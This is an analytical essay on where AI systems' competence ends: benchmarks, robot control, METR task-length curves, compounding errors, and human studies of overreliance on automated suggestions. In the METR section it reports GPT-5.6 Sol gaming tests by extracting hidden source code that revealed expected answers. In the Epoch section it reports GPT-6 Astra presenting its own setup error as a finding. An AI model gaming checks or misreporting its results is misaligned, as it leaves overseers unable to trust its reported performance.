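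Astra's two scores differ by almost 30 points, so the competence envelope is a property of the whole system, including the software that controls what the model can remember. A person who forgot their reasoning after every button press would also do badly at these games. A company could widen or narrow the envelope by changing that software alone.

It is harder to say how much of the rise is generalisation. Developers had eight months to study the format and could have trained their models on similar games, so better coverage may account for part of it. But each game still has rules that the player has to discover. MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning and cautioned against treating it as proof of general intelligence. The caution seems right, because the games respond at once to every action and let a player experiment without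 harming anyone, and few unfamiliar situations in a hospital or a chemical plant allow that.

### Language models at the controls of a robot

Robot control is a harder test of transfer, because people seldom write down how they move their hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model attempted ten tasks, with five practice episodes per task, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, such as the melody to play or the chess puzzle to solve.

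GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Fable 5.2 in 43 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 41. Astra succeeded on every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal on every attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

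Astra's scope is four tasks out of ten if we count only those where the robot succeeded every time. Ten episodes per task is a small sample, and a robot with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all ten about once in nine tries. The scope is much smaller for a household, since few families need help with an abacus and nearly all have dishes and laundry.

General-purpose models nevertheless compete with software built for robots. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, controlling a two-armed robot, succeeded 90% of the time on a test of picking out objects, against 30% for a conventional control program. In November 2026, two language models led the index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot control system.

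Manipulation is still a weak point for general-purpose models. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 covers a simulated contest, RoboColiseum, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four general-purpose models far outscored dedicated programs at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a dedicated program at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model identified a cooking pot correctly but gripped it awkwardly. Given a hint to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

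Many texts mention that pots have handles, so a gap in the training data is a poor explanation for that failure. The model could act on the fact once someone supplied it, but did not apply it unprompted. Performance also depends on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that models mostly fail when they must control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle movement.

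*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model steering a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but when steering the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in a home. But a tester who had used only the written versions would have put all six scenarios inside the models' competence envelope.

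### Office work to a professional standard

Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, has tested models on work that its own staff do. These tasks are useful here because the institute needs the work done and judges the results as it would an employee's. In a first round in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

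A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

With the employee standard as the threshold, every model's scope on these tasks is therefore zero, even though these systems can win unfamiliar games and help solve open problems in mathematics. This is partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and staff now automate part of that step in their daily work. If testers remove each task once models master it, the measured scope will stay near zero however much the models improve.

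Other difficult benchmarks need the same caution. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) published one in *GDPx* at the start of November, and the best model scored 12% on it. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most money, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The benchmark can track progress in those fields, but 12% is not an estimate of how much of the economy's work a model can do.

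Epoch's examples also suggest that unfamiliarity was not the main reason the models fell short. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. Warnings against mistaking an equipment fault for a result are common in scientific writing, so Astra's training data almost certainly included them.

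Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. In-context learning can be enough for a code with a letter and a digit, but a house style is harder to infer. Hong and colleagues found that models in general did better on clearly defined tasks than on tasks that required judgement or picking up patterns from examples.

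A new designer might also get the style wrong in the first week and improve over months of corrections. Models may be worse at learning this way. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play the same complex board game. Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. The newest models came out after that test and may do better.

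### How much of this meaning survives

In 2022 the National Academies committee expected AI to "remain inadequate for recognizing and operating in most novel situations" for the foreseeable future. The committee argued that machine learning relies on pattern recognition and has no model of cause and effect, so an AI system could not predict the results of its actions or learn when to generalise to something new. It concluded that people would have to keep doing substantial portions of certain tasks.

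The committee's forecast about operating in novel situations has held up poorly. A player can hardly beat the human baseline on an unfamiliar game without some way of predicting what its moves will do. But the committee had military operations in mind, where an enemy looks for weaknesses and feedback may come too late, and ARC-AGI-3 tests neither condition. The committee's forecast about *recognising* novel situations needs to be assessed separately, because a model can handle a new situation well without noticing that it is new, or notice and still fail.

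The committee's definition of brittleness would not help predict where a system will fail if training data "covered" every game whose elements appear somewhere in it, because almost nothing would count as novel. Someone could use that reading to defend the definition, since it implies that the models never left the situations covered by their training.

Narrow scope has mostly disappeared for work with text and computers at an everyday standard. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends Fable 5.2 for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. We would expect this if both models could already handle most ordinary requests competently.

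Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots or language models could be applied to about 80% of job tasks in the United States, weighted by working time. The weighting brings the figure closer to a measure of scope than a plain count of tasks, but it is still likely to be too high. Robots can do much of their share only in limited settings, and Epoch's results show that a model can fall far short of an employer's standard on work it can attempt.

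Automation is still narrow in scope in manual work and in work that depends on judgement or on a workplace's unwritten preferences. More coverage of the same kind may help less here than it did for R1, because it is hard to identify what a model lacks when it drops a plate or makes a cluttered chart.

Even so, the physical limits are moving quickly. Playground measures the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and from 25% to 43% in the next three months.

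## Abrupt boundaries, and how sharply general-purpose models fail

A system with a wide competence envelope can still fail suddenly at its edge. In older automation, this often happens because the machine has been correcting for a growing problem and runs out of ways to correct it, like the controller of Bainbridge's leaking tank. Woods calls this decompensation, a word doctors use when a failing heart can no longer compensate.

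An autopilot on a hypothetical ship holds a straight course in a crosswind by turning the rudder 1 degree for every 2 knots of wind. The rudder can turn at most 20 degrees.

1. The wind rises to 10 knots. The autopilot sets 5 degrees of rudder, and the ship stays on course.
2. The wind rises to 38 knots. The autopilot sets 19 degrees, and the ship still stays on course. Anyone watching the compass sees no change.
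3. At 40 knots the rudder reaches its stop. Woods calls this saturation.
4. At 42 knots the ship needs 21 degrees of rudder and cannot have them.

The result depends on what the autopilot does at its limit. If it holds the rudder at 20 degrees, only 2 knots of wind go uncorrected and the ship drifts slowly off course. If it switches itself off and the rudder swings back to the middle, the ship loses all 20 degrees of correction at once. Performance starts to decline when the autopilot has no more correction to add, but it drops abruptly only if the autopilot switches off.

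### Comair Flight 3272

An autopilot disengaged in this way on an Embraer EMB-120, a twin-engined turboprop, near Monroe, Michigan, on 9 January 1997. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998). According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, the aircraft probably gathered a thin, rough layer of ice on the front edges of its wings as it descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet, and the pilots may have been unable to perceive it.

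The aircraft levelled off at 4,000 feet, and the autopilot flew a gentle left turn that controllers had asked for (Los Angeles Times, *Air Crash Investigation Calls for Change in Anti-Icing Procedures*). The ice tended to roll the aircraft further left than the turn required, so the autopilot steered right to keep the bank steady. Then the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled until it was nearly upside down and dived into the ground (Flight Safety Foundation, *Thin, Rough Ice Accumulation Causes Twin-turboprop Aircraft Upset*, 1999), killing all 29 people on board.

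The NTSB found that the pilots might not have noticed the aircraft's performance deteriorating, because the autopilot was flying it through a series of descents, turns and speed reductions. Pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel and could have sped up.

The autopilot was only one factor in the crash. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a page by the US aviation regulator, attributes the loss of control to ice combined with low airspeed and retracted flaps. The NTSB blamed the FAA for failing to require adequate minimum airspeeds in icing. AIN's *Fatal crash shines light on in-flight icing danger* (2009) points out that the NTSB's report covers the autopilot in detail but does not list it among the causes. A crew flying by hand might not have survived either.

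How abrupt the failure appears depends on which measurement is used. The bank angle looked normal until the last moments. The force on the wheel had been building for longer, but the pilots did not feel it because the autopilot was holding the wheel.

### How small errors compound

A language model that works through a long task can also fail with no growing disturbance at all, simply because it has many chances to make a mistake. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is:

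(1 − *e*)^*n*

A model that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. The table gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to each of three levels.

| Reliability per step | 90% success | 50% success | 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 steps | 69 steps | 229 steps |
| 99.9% | 105 steps | 693 steps | 2,301 steps |
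| 99.99% | 1,054 steps | 6,931 steps | 23,025 steps |

In every row, success falls from 90% to 10% as the task becomes about 22 times as long, or about 4.4 doublings, so the decline is gradual rather than abrupt. Making the model ten times as reliable widens the range over which success falls from about 220 steps to about 2,200, but the range still spans the same number of doublings.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes belongs in the 99.9% row, so a model can complete longer tasks by checking its work as well as by making fewer mistakes.

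Scoring can make a gradual change look abrupt. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined reports that abilities appear suddenly as developers make models larger. For example, if a sum has a five-digit answer and the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. Over 92% of the jumps reported on one large collection of tests came from just two scoring methods.

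*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a partial exception. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in pretraining fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. The right scoring also depends on the user. A bank that transfers $58,214 instead of $48,214 has no use for the four correct digits, so a sudden jump in fully correct answers is a real improvement for the bank.

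### A full context window

Some limits are abrupt on any scale. A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and the crucial clause of a contract is on the first page. A file of 199,900 tokens fits. A file of 201,000 tokens is less than 1% longer, but if the software drops the oldest text to make room, the model loses the clause and cannot answer a question about it.

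Performance also declines well before the window is full. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with that fact. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts and 69.7% with 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores.

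Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that models did worse on longer inputs even when the added text was only blank space. The models they tested are now old, and later ones have larger windows. But the size of the window marks only the abrupt limit on input length, and performance can decline gradually before that limit.

### METR's task-length curves

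The best-known measurements of how success rates fall as tasks get longer come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. In the current procedure, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes in much less than two hours.

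Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. This gap measures how abruptly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's curve, the odds of success fall by the same factor each time task length doubles. Going from 80% to 50% success cuts the odds by a factor of 4. Going from 90% to 10% cuts them by a factor of 81, so it takes about 3.2 times as many doublings. The last column below applies this arithmetic to figures from METR's data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

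| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Growth in length that takes success from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | about 100-fold |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | about 240-fold |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | about 350-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | about 1,600-fold |

All four boundaries are far more gradual than the 22-fold slope of independent errors. The exact multiples are very uncertain, partly because few tasks were long enough to test these models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling rate hardly changed.

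Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that reached its limit within the 2-to-30-minute range would appear to decline very gradually with task length, because difficulty barely increases there.

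Cheating can also flatten the curve, because false successes on long tasks make the success rate appear to fall more gradually than it does. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. R&D World reports that Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Metavert adds that in an earlier METR study, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

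In November 2026, METR released new measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models also had to design tests of AI models, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

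The kind of work can matter more than its length. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a critic of such forecasts, and the extrapolation adds its own error. If the comparison is even roughly right, a user could leave the competence envelope by giving the model a messier task of the same length.

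### Whether the gentle slope is real

METR's curves average over many tasks, so they may not show steep falls on individual ones. GPT-5's results suggest that such falls occur. Its horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

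Researchers disagree about how the chance of failure changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute that the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each minute. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth.

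Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve in which the failure rate could rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall for every model. It appeared to fall faster for people, so a person would do better on very long tasks than a model with the same 50% horizon. Ord also warns that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

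Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves cannot support Ord's revised conclusion either. To see why, imagine that half of all tasks are routine and give a model a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work. The other half are awkward and give it a 50% chance. Neither figure ever changes. Average success is 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and 43% on three-hour tasks. The first hour seems to eliminate 30% of attempts, the second 24% of those left, and the third 19%. The model appears to become more reliable as it goes along, but only because most of the long tasks that it completes are routine ones. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

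Zhao's remedy is to compare repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding four times out of four on a task is as likely as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be four times shorter than the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. The outcomes of attempts at the same task are more alike than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that the failure rate rises within a task.

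If we put those averages into Zhao's model, success on a single task falls from 90% to 10% as the task becomes six or seven times as long, a much steeper drop than in any curve in the table above. But the calculation assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Zhao suggests the agreement could instead arise because human time measures difficulty only loosely, so that some tasks are beyond a model and others well within its abilities. Testing the same task at several lengths would help decide between the two explanations.

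Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran tests of this kind on nine older models. In one test, a model had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded every time with 2 and 4 links, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% with 16. If it had been as reliable per link with 16 links as with 8, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time. The boundary between success and failure therefore spanned only slightly more than one doubling of the chain's length.

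The percentages are consistent with about 15 attempts at each length, so the exact shape is uncertain. Across all of Mittal's tests, steady compounding fit 28 of 36 model-task combinations better than a cliff or a straight line did. The exceptions were mostly strong models that stayed near perfect up to a critical length. An evaluator who tested only shorter tasks would have seen the least sign of trouble in these cases.

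### The puzzle dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a more famous report of sudden collapse, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As they approached that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

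The number of disks is a misleading measure of the puzzle's difficulty, because a tower of *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for two imaginary models that make independent errors.

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% reliable per move | 99.99% reliable per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
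| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

On a chart that runs to 20 disks, either model's success rate would seem to drop abruptly, even though its reliability per move never changes.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus, made two other objections. The first was that the models could not have written out the longest solutions, because Apple allowed 64,000 tokens and 15 disks would need more than 160,000 even at five tokens a move. The second was that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but both objections are correct.

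Output limits do not explain all the failures, since a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi solution needs only about 5,000 tokens by the same estimate and would have fitted easily. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiments and found that models still had trouble at around eight disks, but could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Compounding errors do not fully explain the failures either, since one of the models Apple tested could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but not a river crossing of 11.

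Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, then solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They supplied the strategy to a small OpenAI model. Each call gave the model only the current position and required a single move, and the software accepted a move once enough calls agreed on it. The boundary had depended heavily on how engineers arranged the work. The model had not become better at planning, but the system no longer needed one model to make a million correct moves in a row.

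### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested the convenient assumption that errors are independent. Each model received a list that paired words with numbers. At each turn it received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any decline in performance came from carrying out the steps.

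Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even in models that were perfect on the first turn. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer wrong answers. Models made more errors on later turns when their history contained more errors. This makes sense for a system trained to continue text, because a wrong total is more likely to follow a page of wrong totals than a page of right ones. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history was free of errors, so length alone caused part of the decline.

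The rise in errors after a first mistake matters when someone can repair the work afterwards, but not when one mistake ruins the task. A model that gets 1% of 1,000 ledger entries wrong leaves about 10 errors to correct, but it leaves about 90 if its error rate jumps to 10% after the first mistake. Mittal found a similar decline in long tasks, where accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

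Success fell faster with task length when Mittal shortened the history, presumably because this removed the model's working as well as its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues could safely discard the history because a Tower of Hanoi position contains everything needed for the next move, which is true of few office tasks.

Larger models could carry out more steps in Sinha and colleagues' test, but they were no less prone to repeat their own errors. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Developers do most of this reasoning training after pretraining.

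### Where pretraining softens the edge

General-purpose models have most clearly softened the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases. MYCIN could do nothing with a bacterium missing from its list, whereas GPT-4 still decoded some of the cipher messages with unlikely answers. A model trained on many related cases can draw on them when a new case differs slightly.

As horizons grow from minutes to days, the fall from good to bad performance spans more hours of work but about the same number of doublings in task length. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. Both pretraining and post-training contributed to this progress, but the curves don't show how much each contributed.

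Pretraining on more text does not make a fixed limit on input or output less abrupt. Developers can raise the limit, but a document one page over it still loses a page.

The unsettled question about what happens within a task matters when deciding whether to hand over a job twice as long as the last one. If a model completes the shorter job 80% of the time, doubling the length would reduce its success rate to about 70% on the averaged curve for the early Mythos Preview, 64% with a constant failure rate, and about 50% in Zhao's model with the averages above. Trying the model on a few of the longer jobs would be a better guide than any of these figures.

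## Hidden boundaries: what users can and cannot foresee

A boundary can be hidden from users because they cannot predict that a task will fail, or because the failed result looks like a success. Trying a model on a few long jobs is therefore a useful test only if someone can tell which attempts failed.

Imagine an app that turns photographs of receipts into expense claims. Sometimes it leaves the amount blank, and nothing about the receipt shows that this will happen. The user cannot foresee this fault but notices it at once and types in the amount. The app also records every foreign price as if it were in dollars. A claim of $40 for a €40 lunch looks normal, but a user who knows about the fault can enter foreign receipts by hand. Occasionally the app reads an 8 as a 3 on a receipt that looks as clear as the rest. The user cannot foresee this error, and can notice it only by comparing every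 claim with its receipt.

People who let AI agents act for them depend more on foreseeing faults than people who use AI to write drafts, because a draft can be corrected after a fault is noticed, while an agent may have already sent the email or deleted the files. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society urges the US Congress to prohibit AI in critical uses such as aviation and healthcare unless it meets a list of conditions. One condition is that people can see how well the system is performing now and how able it is to perform tasks in current and upcoming situations.

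Knowing which tasks usually fail doesn't mean being able to recognise a failed attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) makes this point about software that predicts whether an agent's attempt at a task will fail. Suppose agents fail 90 of 100 attempts at task A and 10 of 100 attempts at task B, and a predictor rates every attempt at A as risky and every attempt at B as safe. A common test picks one failed and one successful attempt at random and checks how often the failed one has the higher risk rating. Counting ties as half, this predictor scores 90%, yet it cannot tell a good attempt at A from a bad one. Similarly, someone who knows that a model is good at translation and poor at page layout can decide which tasks to give it, but may still be unable to tell whether a particular translation is bad.

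### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Airline crews often change their route in flight to avoid storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how a computer's suggestions affect that choice. They recruited 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of a planning program. Every version displayed the weather on a map and calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for any route. The versions differed in how much the computer proposed:

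- **Sketching only:** Pilots built their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- **Suggestions on request:** Pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** The computer also displayed a route at the start of each case, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

The pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. In the first, a line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of it. Most of those who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which turned in close to the storm, while most of the sketchers stayed further away. The sketchers had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the point where they could turn, saw how near the storm would be, and wondered whether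 the forecast was right. Most of the others looked at a finished line on a national map and thought it looked fine.

All the routes in that case were acceptable. In the second case, the suggestions helped. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north, while four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds. The southern route took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

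Layton and colleagues chose the third case to expose a weakness in the program, which treated weather forecasts as certain. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. The route also passed very close to the forecast position of an intense storm. A western route was safer, but the eastern route could look better on the screen because it met the limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, while the western route had moderate turbulence in its last third.

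| Pilots out of ten | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Third case: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third case: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report for NASA on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues state that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, but the counts were only four and one. If five of the 20 pilots in those two groups would have taken the eastern route whatever the design, random assignment would put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The first case is much better evidence that the design affected what pilots chose, since chance would rarely produce a split of two, nine and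 nine.

The last row of the table is evidence that pilots did not trust the computer blindly. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several plotted the western route and rejected it solely because of the moderate turbulence. They could think of no other option, so they went back to the computer's suggestion without asking what would happen if the forecast around it was wrong. Afterwards, one of them said the western route was preferable, as did the sketcher who had arrived at the eastern route unaided. Both could recognise the poor route, but did not do so while choosing. Layton and colleagues consider the label "overreliance" too shallow to explain this.

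The program's designers also had trouble foreseeing its effects. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise this would happen in the first case until they saw the results.

In 1997 Smith and colleagues published results from 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The earlier experiment also had 30 pilots, so the dispatchers are probably the only new evidence. The researchers concluded that seeing a computer's suggestion early can influence how a person assesses the situation, as well as how they compare the options. This weakens the usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to a human, because the computer has already influenced the judgement the human would use to catch its mistake.

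### Consultants with GPT-4

A pilot who remembered that the program took forecasts literally could have predicted which suggestions to distrust. Users of a general-purpose model seldom have a fault that simple to remember. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested how professionals fare without one in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment first circulated in 2023 and later published in *Organization Science*. They divided 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group into three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and one had GPT-4 plus a short training session on writing prompts.

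One set of consultants received 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and writing a press release for it. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% higher.

The researchers gave the other set a single task, chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but the interviews included details that changed the answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and training. The consultants with AI also argued their recommendations better, even when they had picked the wrong brand, so a manager would have had less reason to suspect the wrong ones.

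The researchers picked the task because GPT-4 would fail it, so the result does not show how often consultants meet such tasks. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a current one might well find the clues in the interviews. But the experiment does show why this kind of limit is hard to foresee. Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work, and most people could do the second one without help, so a consultant who judged it by its difficulty for people would have had no reason to expect GPT-4 to fail. The training session did not warn of this either.

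### Judging a model by a few of its answers

Nobody can try a model on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tests, which covered school subjects, professional subjects and reasoning puzzles.

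For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to learn to predict them. The small model estimated a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A correct answer to an easy question about colours hardly moved people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a mistake on the easy question was much more likely to change them.

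When people saw Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answer one question correctly, they became more confident that it would answer a related one, as a teacher might reasonably do with a pupil. In each of the following examples, the model got the related question wrong. It worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. It tracked where one footballer ended up after a series of swaps but failed on almost the same question about a teammate. It correctly answered a question about what the philosopher Hume thought morality rests on, but could not pick out which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

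Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be worse to use if users misjudge what it can do. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. The user soon sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing the second model do multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with the first model.

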